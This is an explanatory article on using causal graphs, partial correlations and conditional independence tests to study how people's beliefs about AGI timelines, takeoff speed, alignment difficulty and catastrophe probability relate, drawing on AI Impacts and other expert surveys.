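# Conditional independence tests and causal discovery on one-time surveys of AI risk beliefs

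## What would it mean for one AI belief to cause another?

Causal discovery is a set of statistical methods for inferring which variables influence which from the associations between them. Geneticists and neuroscientists use it, and psychologists have begun to apply it to what people think. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) describes one such study, on intentions to vaccinate against Covid-19. The researchers found several indirect paths between political affiliation and those intentions, which ran through beliefs about such things as how dangerous the disease is and how likely a person is to catch it.

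Views about the risks of AI invite the same treatment. Four beliefs come up again and again:

- *Timelines* are a person's view of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Definitions of AGI vary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses the term for AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.
- *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI improves as it nears and passes human level. Human-level AI could come as a bolt from the blue, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* puts it, or follow years of systems that are nearly as capable.
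- *Alignment difficulty* is how hard it will be to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend.
- *Catastrophe probability*, often written p(doom), is the chance a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a disaster of similar scale.

It helps to score all four beliefs in the same direction, so that a higher score means sooner, faster, harder or more likely. People who score high on one often seem to score high on the others. A one-time survey, which records each respondent's answers once, can show whether they do. But it doesn't show how the answers came to match, because it compares people with one another and doesn't track how anyone's thinking develops.

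### Three explanations for the same pattern

The explanation most flattering to respondents is that they reason from premises to a conclusion. A respondent looks at recent progress and settles on a date for AGI, considers whether AI will speed up its own development, reads some of the technical literature on alignment, and combines what they conclude into an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. One premise may also support another. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may conclude that alignment is harder, because developers would have less time to correct their mistakes.

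The reasoning can also run the other way. A person may settle on a catastrophe probability first, because of a vivid essay or a gut feeling, and then adopt the timelines and takeoff speed that fit it. This is called bottom-line inference, after an image of arguments in general from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), in which someone writes a conclusion at the bottom of a blank page and then fills in the arguments above it. Arguments added afterward cannot change whether the conclusion is right.

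Laboratory experiments show that people's conclusions can change how they judge the premises. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had college students rate a number of arguments in isolation. The students then read a complex legal case in which those arguments conflicted, reached a verdict, and rated the arguments again. Their second ratings had shifted to fit the verdict. This shows that the mechanism exists, but a mock case with student jurors is little evidence of how much it shapes anyone's view of AI. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) use the same tendency to make beliefs cohere to explain many biases, including motivated and ideological reasoning.

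Alternatively, none of the four beliefs may affect any other. A shared disposition, meaning an unmeasured trait or general outlook, may push all of a person's answers in the same direction. Pessimism, distrust of institutions, or a taste for dramatic stories about technology could do this. For example, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes the relative inaction of machine learning researchers over AGI more to their mindset than to any confident set of beliefs.

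The disposition may come from other people rather than from temperament. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) argued that very few people build systems of ideas, and that everyone else receives these systems from them in "packages", learning which ideas go together but often not why. He expected a large majority of Americans to have absorbed the notion that Communists are atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. The ideas in a package can also change. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, and the arguments for that alliance were equally good. A newcomer to AI risk could similarly pick up short timelines, fast takeoff and hard alignment as a set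 from one online community, without deriving any of these beliefs from another.

### The general factor of doom

Jeffrey Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, named this kind of suspicion and proposed a way to test it. The post starts with a 2019 survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were *more* opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than their less pessimistic colleagues. This looked backwards to Heninger, since people who think the present plan is failing ought to be more willing to discuss another one. Heninger guessed that each expert has an overall sense of how doomed the climate is, and that the answers to specific questions mostly express it. An expert who feels doom would then call the damage severe, the mitigation useless and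 the geoengineering hopeless.

The proposed test is to ask questions that are all relevant to doom but have no obvious connection to one another. Heninger's climate examples were how much one degree of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon, how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and what would happen to vegetation if aerosols scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. Someone with a detailed model of the world has no particular reason to pair a pessimistic answer about the monsoon with a high forecast of American emissions. If the answers to all four questions were correlated anyway, that would be evidence for a general factor.

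Heninger then listed nine questions about AI. They cover timelines and takeoff, several aspects of alignment difficulty, the chance of extinction if nobody solves alignment, and how hard it is to design and to enforce good governance. Heninger described the evidence that people's answers to these correlate as a vague impression, and a quick check of a few pairs of answers in an existing survey of machine learning researchers did not support it. In a footnote, Heninger suggests setting each of the nine answers at random to "doomy" or "not doomy" and trying to write a plausible future that fits. The more of the 512 combinations that make a believable story, the stranger it is if most people's answers are nearly all doomy or nearly all hopeful.

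The hypothesis could fit either of two explanations above, because Heninger left open where the sense of doom comes from. He said it might come from thinking about one specific question or from being a pessimist in general. If people first settle on their p(doom) and derive their other answers from it, that is bottom-line inference. If general pessimism produces the p(doom) along with the other answers, it is a shared disposition. If someone talked respondents out of a high p(doom), bottom-line reasoners would also expect longer timelines, while pessimists would not change theirs.

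Readers of Heninger's post on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection. In the top-rated comment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, wrote that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". Short timelines leave the world less time to prepare, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to react and fix what goes wrong, so both should raise p(doom). The relationship between timelines and takeoff speed is more contentious, including whether it is positive or negative. Heninger had granted that some pairs of answers should be correlated, and found it suspicious only if all of them were.

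Another commenter, Richard Korzekwa, tried to say which ones. He argued that many worried people think current research will lead to AGI by default, with relatively little warning. That view is a reason to expect short timelines, a fast takeoff and hard alignment. It is a much weaker reason for other things the same people tend to believe, for instance that smaller AI accidents will not improve anyone's behaviour at all, or that the cost of computing power will keep falling on trend. Kokotajlo agreed that beliefs of this second sort should correlate only mildly with timelines and takeoff, and proposed measuring the actual correlations to gauge the bias. A commenter writing as leogao defended the correlations by saying that the nine questions test a similar underlying model in different ways. leogao's own answers were mixed, and included short timelines and a fast takeoff but also the view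 that teaching an AI a value system would not be hard.

Even the climate finding has a possible innocent explanation. One commenter pointed out that an expert who favours cutting emissions may oppose geoengineering because they see it as a competitor to that plan.

These replies don't invalidate Heninger's test, but it cannot be run on the four beliefs alone. It needs questions that no argument connects, and well-known arguments connect timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and catastrophe probability. We would expect those four to correlate under any of the three explanations. Korzekwa's example adds a further problem: the view that AGI is a default destination is a belief with reasons behind it, but if no survey question covers it, its effect on the answers looks just like that of a gloomy temperament.

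### What a causal claim about beliefs says

The three explanations differ about what causes what, so we need to define a causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an idea popular among scientists and statisticians, that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way would change E. On this view, a person's timelines cause their catastrophe estimate if changing only their timelines would change the estimate too.

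"Alone" is the difficult word. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so a low reading is a good sign that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down by hand brings no storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference with a "do" operator for values that somebody sets rather than observes:

P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm).

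A one-time survey can estimate quantities like the one on the left. For example, it can show that people with short timelines give higher catastrophe estimates. The causal claim is about how people's catastrophe estimates would respond if an intervention set their timelines.

The philosopher James Woodward defines "alone" with four conditions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people's timelines affect their catastrophe estimates and gives them a report arguing that AGI is five years away.

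1. The report must settle the readers' timelines by itself, overriding whatever had settled them before.
2. It must not affect the catastrophe estimate by any route that bypasses timelines, as a report written in a frightening tone would.
3. Whatever decides who reads it must not also affect the estimate by another route. If anxious people seek the report out, this fails, and so experimenters hand such material out at random.
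4. It must leave the reader's other grounds for the estimate as they were, except for grounds that shift because the timelines shifted.

Few real messages would directly change only one belief. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that attempts to change one psychological variable are likely to be "fat-handed", meaning that they change several at once. They are also likely to be "soft", meaning that they influence the variable without fixing its value. For example, an argument that AGI is five years away is nearly always also an argument about the pace of progress, so it changes beliefs about takeoff speed as well as timelines. Eronen adds that researchers can realistically hold confounding factors fixed only across groups, and that a finding about a group does not justify conclusions about its individual members. The causal claim is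 still meaningful, because a claim about what would happen if only one belief were directly changed can be true even if nobody knows how to make that change.

The claim is also about minds, and it is easily confused with a claim about AI. Whether people who come to expect a fast takeoff then raise their estimates of catastrophe is a question of psychology, and the answer could be no even if everybody agreed that they ought to. Kokotajlo's "should" concerns the separate question of whether a fast takeoff would make catastrophe more likely, which is about technology and institutions.

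Converse made a related distinction between two kinds of constraint among beliefs. Static constraint is how well one attitude predicts another across people. Dynamic constraint is how likely it is that a person who changes one idea would have to change another. Political scientists measured static constraint for decades but rarely tested dynamic constraint. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments on members of the public and political elites. They found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among respondents whose attitudes were correlated. They suggest that elites may hold matching positions partly because others are more likely to criticize them for inconsistency. Arguments may connect AI beliefs more closely than they connect opinions on, say, taxes and foreign policy, but these experiments give a direct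 reason not to infer influence from a correlation between attitudes.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph represents such claims with a node for each belief and arrows for direct influence, meaning influence that does not pass through any other belief in the graph. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) defines the arrow in terms of an experiment. If X → Y and every other variable in the graph is held fixed, then forcing X to vary makes Y vary too, but forcing Y to vary does not make X vary. The usual kind of causal graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A DAG therefore cannot represent two beliefs that each influence the other.

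Three beliefs joined by two arrows can form a chain, a fork or a collider. Conditional independence distinguishes these structures. Two answers are conditionally independent if they carry no information about each other once a third answer is known.

Take the chain *takeoff speed → alignment difficulty → catastrophe probability*. People who expect a fast takeoff conclude that alignment will be hard, and people who think alignment hard conclude that catastrophe is likely. Across all respondents, takeoff speed and catastrophe probability correlate. Among respondents who all give the same answer on alignment difficulty, the correlation vanishes, because takeoff speed mattered only through that answer. Write S for takeoff speed, A for alignment difficulty and C for catastrophe probability. The chain implies

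P(S, A, C) = P(S) P(A | S) P(C | A),

and dividing both sides by P(A) gives P(S, C | A) = P(S | A) P(C | A). That is the definition of conditional independence.

Reversing the first arrow gives the fork *takeoff speed ← alignment difficulty → catastrophe probability*. Perhaps people who find AI systems opaque, and therefore hard to align, infer both that capabilities will jump without warning and that catastrophe is likely. Here P(S, A, C) = P(A) P(S | A) P(C | A), and dividing by P(A) gives the same equation as before. Takeoff speed and catastrophe probability are correlated overall but independent once alignment difficulty is fixed. The reversed chain, from catastrophe probability to takeoff speed, gives the same result. The three graphs describe different ways people might reason, but no test of independence on these three answers can distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's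 *Causal Models* (2018) calls such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class.

In a collider, such as *takeoff speed (S) → catastrophe probability (C) ← alignment difficulty (A)*, two unrelated premises feed one conclusion. Then P(S, A, C) = P(S) P(A) P(C | S, A), and summing over C leaves P(S, A) = P(S) P(A), so the premises are independent. Fixing the conclusion makes them dependent. In an invented sample of 400 respondents, 100 hold each combination of fast or slow takeoff with hard or easy alignment, and everyone reports a high catastrophe probability except those who expect both a slow takeoff and easy alignment. Among all 400, half of each takeoff group thinks alignment is hard. Among the 300 who report a high catastrophe probability, that is still true of half the fast-takeoff group (100 of 200), but it is true of all 100 who expect a slow takeoff, because those who expect a slow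 takeoff and easy alignment have been excluded. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* retells Pearl's everyday example, in which a sprinkler turns on at random, whatever the weather. On its own, the sprinkler gives no information about rain, but if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained.

Conditional independence tests can provide evidence about causal direction only because of this asymmetry, which also lets us draw the rival explanations as different causal graphs. Under pure reasoning from premises, catastrophe probability is a collider, with an arrow coming in from each of the other three beliefs. Under bottom-line inference, it is the middle of a fork, with an arrow going out to each of them. A shared disposition is also the middle of a fork, with arrows to all four beliefs, but nobody can hold it fixed because the survey has no question about it.

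### Three assumptions

To get from a graph to a pattern of independencies, and from the pattern back to a graph, researchers lean on three assumptions.

Under the *causal Markov condition*, a variable is independent, given its direct causes, of everything in the graph except its own direct and indirect effects. The calculations above rely on this condition, which can fail when two variables overlap in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two sums, X + Y and Y + Z, which correlate because they share Y, even though neither causes the other. Similarly, a question about the chance of catastrophe "from misaligned AI" overlaps with a question about alignment difficulty.

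*Faithfulness* is the converse condition that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. For example, believing in short timelines might raise people's catastrophe estimates directly, but also persuade them that AGI will resemble today's systems and so be easier to align, which lowers their estimates by the same amount. Timelines and catastrophe probability would then look unrelated even though one causes the other. *Graphical Causal Models* compares this exact cancellation to an "elaborate conspiracy" that almost any change in the effect sizes would undo.

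*Causal sufficiency* requires that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Zhu and colleagues concede that this may be hard to satisfy in psychology. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (Huber, 2024) uses unobserved personality traits that affect both education and earnings as an example of a hidden common cause. For AI beliefs, a hidden trait of that kind is one of the three explanations under dispute. An analyst who has only the four answers and assumes causal sufficiency has ruled out a shared disposition before looking at the data.

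## Which surveys ask about these beliefs together, and what correlations do they report?

Heninger relied only on an impression. Measuring how these beliefs correlate requires asking the same people several of these questions and comparing the answers person by person. Medians aren't enough, because if half the respondents expect AGI soon and half think alignment is hard, those could be the same people or two groups that barely overlap, and the medians would be the same either way.

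### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

The largest dataset comes from AI Impacts, the group that published Heninger's post. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025). They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on risk would have little extra reason to respond. In total, 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those contacted.

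The survey has questions close to all four beliefs. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of each question and the number of usable answers.

- *Timelines.* Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half of them named the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. There were 1,714 answers. A separate group of 774 dated the full automation of all occupations instead.
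- *Takeoff speed.* There were three questions, and each person who reached this topic got one. The first summarized an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and then asked "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" (299 answers). Another asked for the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years of HLMI (298). The last asked for the chance, over the same periods, of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" (282).
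- *Alignment difficulty.* Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It holds that a powerful system will pursue the objective it was given even where that objective leaves out something people care about. One of the questions that followed was "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" (1,274).
- *Catastrophe probability.* Respondents gave the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For 1,321 of them the cause was future advances in AI, and for 661 it was a human inability to control advanced AI. Another 655 got the first version with a limit of 100 years.

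Respondents gave these answers before three years of rapid progress, so the levels are out of date. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. About 57% called Russell's problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and the median extinction estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. For a study of correlations, the spread of answers matters more than their level, and these answers varied widely. For instance, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely to be correct, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

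None of the questions measures its belief perfectly. The alignment question is relative to other open problems in AI, so respondents who find all of them formidable and respondents who find all of them manageable would both answer "as hard". The extinction question about losing control includes a failure of alignment in its wording, and this kind of overlap in content can violate the causal Markov condition.

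Answers to the version with a 100-year limit depend on when respondents expect HLMI. Someone who expects no HLMI until 2150 can hardly give a high chance of AI-caused extinction by 2123, even if they are sure that HLMI will be lethal whenever it comes. A correlation between timelines and this answer would be weak evidence about whether people think an early arrival is more dangerous.

Another question, which almost everybody (2,704 people) answered, avoids that problem. Respondents assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because HLMI is taken as given and there is no deadline, the date a respondent expects for HLMI doesn't arithmetically affect the answer. If people with short timelines gave the worst outcome a higher probability, it would be because they inferred one belief from the other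 or because some other factor influenced both.

### How many people answered all four kinds of question?

AI Impacts kept the survey short by sending most questions to random subsets of respondents. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that most questions went to 5% to 50% of respondents, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The small number of answers per question comes from this design, not from people skipping questions they disliked.

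Grace and colleagues don't say how many people answered all four kinds of question, but it is possible to estimate. According to the FAQ, the random draws at different stages of the survey were uncorrelated, except that each person kept the same format for all questions about dates. The shares can therefore be multiplied. Adding up the versions gives 879 answers on takeoff speed and 2,637 on extinction, so the expected number of people with an answer of every kind is

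2,778 × (1,714 / 2,778) × (879 / 2,778) × (1,274 / 2,778) × (2,637 / 2,778) ≈ 236.

The true number could be nearer 270, because some of the missing answers belong to the same 5% of people who dropped out partway. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers online, so readers can check the exact number.

But those 236 or so people did not all answer the same four questions. The same multiplication shows how quickly the number falls if an analyst insists on identical wording, choosing the most common version each time:

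| Requirement | Expected number of people |
|---|---|
| Any question of each kind | 236 |
| The same question on takeoff speed | 80 |
| Also the same format for timelines | 41 |
| Also the same question on extinction | 20 |

Using the "extremely bad" outcome instead of the extinction question would raise the last figure to about 42. Grace and colleagues also combine the two timeline formats by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers. This recovers more respondents but mixes formats that produce systematically different dates.

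More data are available for pairs of beliefs. By the same method, about 1,600 people answered both a timeline and an extinction question. The pair with the fewest respondents is takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, with about 400. An analyst could estimate all six correlations, each from a somewhat different set of people. Random assignment would make the estimates less precise but would not bias them.

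### What the AI Impacts answers show so far

Grace and colleagues do not report those six correlations, but they do report differences between regions. Respondents whose undergraduate degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Pooling these groups would tend to create one of the six correlations, a positive one between short timelines and high catastrophe estimates, even if the two were unrelated within every region.

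Region is probably a proxy for something else, such as local attitudes to technology, but it is in the data, so an analyst can control for it. The regional difference may also depend on the question, since the median for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in every region.

Another result complicates the idea of a general factor of doom. Many people who gave bad outcomes a high probability did the same for good ones, even though their five probabilities had to add up to 100%. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

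A single scale from pessimistic to optimistic describes these people poorly. Some of them may believe that AI will change everything, for better or worse. Someone who believes this would tend to expect short timelines and a fast takeoff, and to give catastrophe a higher probability, without being pessimistic. This belief would count as a shared disposition in the sense used here, but it is not the one Heninger had in mind.

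Heninger's quick check used the previous AI Impacts survey, which ran in the summer of 2022 and had 738 respondents and very similar questions. It compared three pairs of answers:

- the chance of tenfold faster technological progress two years after human-level AI, and the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing;
- the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI within 20 years;
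- the chance of extinction through loss of control, and the chance of human-level AI within 10 years.

Heninger gave no coefficients and was not sure what the apparent lack of correlation meant. It could mean that machine learning researchers have several detailed models of the future, or that they don't have even a simple one. Heninger also warned that a survey of machine learning researchers probably cannot show whether AI *safety* researchers have a general factor of doom.

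The check is also weak evidence because probably few people answered both questions. Only 162 people in 2022 answered the extinction question about losing control, and only about 230 of the timeline answers were in the format that gives a probability within 10 years. If the draws were independent in 2022 too, roughly 50 to 70 people answered both. A modest correlation is hard to see in a scatter plot with so few points, especially when most of the extinction estimates are near zero. Still, a correlation strong enough to suggest that one feeling drives all the answers should have been visible, and Heninger didn't see one.

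### Safety leaders in February 2026

Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, are closer to the population Heninger wanted to know about. In a February 2026 survey, 59 attendees allowed their answers to be made public. Attendees gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. They also gave a probability that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The medians were 2033 and 25%, and the risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

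The correlation between the AGI year and the risk estimate was r = −0.25, so respondents who gave later years tended to give lower risk estimates. Kokotajlo's argument predicts this direction, but the relationship is much weaker than the heavy correlation he thought there should be.

A linear fit on AGI dates explains about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. Because those estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, the fit predicts a risk about 6 points higher for a person whose AGI date was one standard deviation earlier than average. With 59 people, a correlation of this size just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which leaves little variation in timelines to correlate with the risk estimates.

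The latest date anyone gave was 2045, which leaves 55 years for a catastrophe before the 2100 deadline, so the deadline doesn't explain this correlation in the way that a 100-year limit could in the AI Impacts data. The risk question didn't mention AI, however, so an attendee's estimate could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently, and some did not count a future in which AI systems are in charge but human values survive.

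The survey had no question about takeoff speed or alignment difficulty, but it did ask whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. This is a second sign that shorter timelines go together with more concern about misalignment, but respondents' answers also depend on how much money and effort they think the problem already gets.

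### Field's network of correlations

Of these researchers, only Field has published a picture of the correlations among many beliefs at once. Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship in Cambridge and received 111 responses from about 1,090 emails. Most of the people contacted had written machine learning papers for the NeurIPS conference, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship programme as Field.

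Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments for existential risk, and derived the statements from those objections. The statements only loosely match the four beliefs. None is about takeoff speed or involves estimating a probability.

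Field found two clusters of beliefs, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent." In the first, people who agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. In the second, people who agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced AI also tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

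The network diagram has a node for each of these five statements and a sixth for timelines. Field drew an edge between two nodes if their correlation was at least .25 with a p-value below .05, and made the edge bolder for stronger correlations. In a sample of 111, any correlation above about .19 has a p-value below .05, so the .25 cut-off alone determines which edges appear.

The diagram can show only a limited amount about how beliefs depend on one another, because Field chose the five statements with the strongest correlations, so a dense network was to be expected. An omitted statement, that some AIs may be moral patients whose welfare matters, hardly correlated with the others. This is weak evidence against the idea that one attitude to AI influences every answer, though it is not obvious which answer to that statement would be the pessimistic one.

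The edges are also plain correlations, which do not distinguish direct connections from indirect ones. If two statements each correlate at .6 with a third and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at .6 × .6 = .36, and the diagram will show an edge between them.

Finally, the timeline node records when people want AGI to be built, not when they expect it. The question was "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?", with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in three years and kill everyone has very short timelines in the usual sense, but would pick "never" here. Field reports that this node is strongly correlated with views on how serious the risk is, but that is no evidence about whether expecting AGI soon makes people more worried. The statement closest to an expectation is that AGI is "too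 far away to be worth worrying about", which mixes a forecast with a judgement about priorities.

Field's clusters are groups of statements whose answers correlate, which does not imply that experts divide into two kinds. The same correlations would appear if experts' views varied along a single scale from "tool" to "agent", with most people near the middle.

Field explains the pattern partly by knowledge, suggesting that scepticism may come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation) were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (r = −.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always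 turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity could also result from concern, since worried people have more reason to read about alignment. Or both could come from belonging to a community that teaches the vocabulary and the conclusions together, as in Converse's packages.

In the survey's one experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts (three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI), then had respondents rate the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had made a difference. If a text had clearly changed a single belief, researchers could have checked whether the other beliefs changed too.

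### Other surveys, and newer ones

Several other datasets cover less of this question. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people working on long-term AI risk two questions about the chance that humanity would lose most of the value of its future because of AI. In one, the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. These questions are so similar that their answers should correlate whatever the respondents' reasons. Heninger also mentions a graph that Bensinger posted on Twitter, which seemed to show a correlation between two doom-related questions and a split into two camps. The graph came with a warning that it was "chock full of huge outrageous errors".

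Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decision-making, had people rate 16 concerns about AI. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and one factor dominated the results. The second finding nearly follows from the first, because when 16 answers correlate at 0.48 on average, the weighted sum that best summarizes them must capture at least (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 51% of their total variance. These results are the strongest published hint of a general factor, but all 16 items measure worry, and people who tend to worry about everything could still make careful and independent forecasts of dates and speeds.

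Bao and colleagues used a different method, latent profile analysis, to study 2,352 AI scientists. It assumes that a population is a mixture of a few hidden types and estimates which type each person most likely belongs to. This addresses the question that Field's clusters leave open, whether there are different kinds of respondent, but it doesn't show whether one belief leads to another. In its usual form, the method also assumes that answers are unrelated within each type, so the hidden type explains every correlation by construction.

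The 2023 AI Impacts survey is still the main source for the four beliefs. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and announced its results as "coming soon", but a brief search in December 2026 found no published results from it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 human experts who had answered the extinction question in 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers polled favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Like Field's timeline question, that result records what people want to happen.

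### Which survey measures which belief?

Only the AI Impacts surveys have a question for each of the four beliefs.

| Survey | Timelines | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Yes | Yes, in three versions | Relative to other AI problems | Yes, in several versions |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes, from any cause |
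| Field, 2025 | When people want AGI, and whether it is too far off to worry about | No | Indirectly, through off switches and self-preservation | Indirectly, through whether risks are overstated |
| Bensinger, 2021 | No | No | No | Yes, in two versions |

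## What does a partial correlation between two beliefs show?

Field's network has an edge wherever two answers correlate, so it mixes direct connections with indirect ones. A partial correlation is the usual tool for separating them. It is the correlation left between two variables after an analyst removes the linear influence of other variables from both. For variables X and Y and a single control Z, the formula is

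r(XY·Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) × r(YZ)] / √{[1 − r(XZ)²] × [1 − r(YZ)²]}.

The numerator subtracts the correlation that X and Y would have if Z were all that connected them. For two statements that each correlate at .6 with a third and at .36 with each other, this leaves .36 − .6 × .6 = 0, and the edge between them disappears. The denominator rescales the result, because X and Y vary less once the part that Z predicts is removed.

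The partial correlation between X and Y given Z can be computed from two linear regressions, one predicting X from Z and the other predicting Y from Z. Each person has a residual in each regression, which is how far they fall above or below the prediction, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. If X is timelines, Y is catastrophe probability and Z is takeoff speed, it shows whether, among people with the same view of takeoff, those who expect AGI sooner also tend to give higher catastrophe estimates.

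### An invented example with four beliefs

Take an invented population in which we know exactly how the beliefs arise. Write S for timelines (sooner), F for takeoff speed (faster), H for alignment difficulty (harder) and C for catastrophe probability. Each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and

F = 0.5 S + other influences,
C = 0.4 F + 0.5 H + other influences.

The "other influences" are unrelated to each other and to the beliefs on the right-hand side. Timelines and alignment difficulty are also unrelated. The causal graph is S → F → C ← H, with a chain from timelines to catastrophe probability and a collider at catastrophe probability.

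In a very large one-time survey of this invented population, S and F would correlate at .5, F and C at .4, and H and C at .5. Timelines (S) and catastrophe probability (C) would correlate at .5 × .4 = .2, through takeoff speed (F). H would not correlate with S or F.

Controlling for takeoff speed removes the correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability, since the numerator of the partial correlation is .2 − .5 × .4 = 0. Equivalently, the residuals S − 0.5F and C − 0.4F have a covariance of .2 − .4 × .5 − .5 × .4 + .5 × .4 = 0.

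Timelines still affect these invented people's catastrophe estimates. If an intervention made everyone expect AGI one standard deviation sooner, those estimates would rise by 0.2 standard deviations on average, because people would also come to expect a faster takeoff. The partial correlation of zero means only that timelines have no *direct* influence on the estimate. The plain correlation of .2 equals the total effect here only because nothing else connects the two beliefs.

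### When is a zero a real independence?

A partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence if the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution. In such a distribution, every relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, so a correlation captures all the dependence. It isn't enough for each answer separately to have a bell-shaped distribution.

Without this condition, errors can occur in both directions. Suppose that, among people with the same view of takeoff, those with very early or very late timelines gave high catastrophe estimates and those in the middle gave low ones. The partial correlation could be zero even though knowing a person's timeline would help a lot in predicting their estimate. Conversely, two beliefs might both be high at each extreme of a third belief and otherwise unrelated. A linear adjustment for the third belief would not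 remove this shared pattern, so the partial correlation would stay positive even though the two beliefs were conditionally independent. Real answers are never exactly Gaussian, because people round them and many bunch near zero.

An estimate from a sample also varies by chance, so researchers need a test of whether it differs from zero. The standard one is Fisher's z test. With n respondents and k control variables,

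z = √(n − k − 3) × arctanh(r), where arctanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so the sampling error is about the same size whatever the true correlation. If the true value is zero and the data are Gaussian, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Each control weakens the test as much as losing one respondent would.

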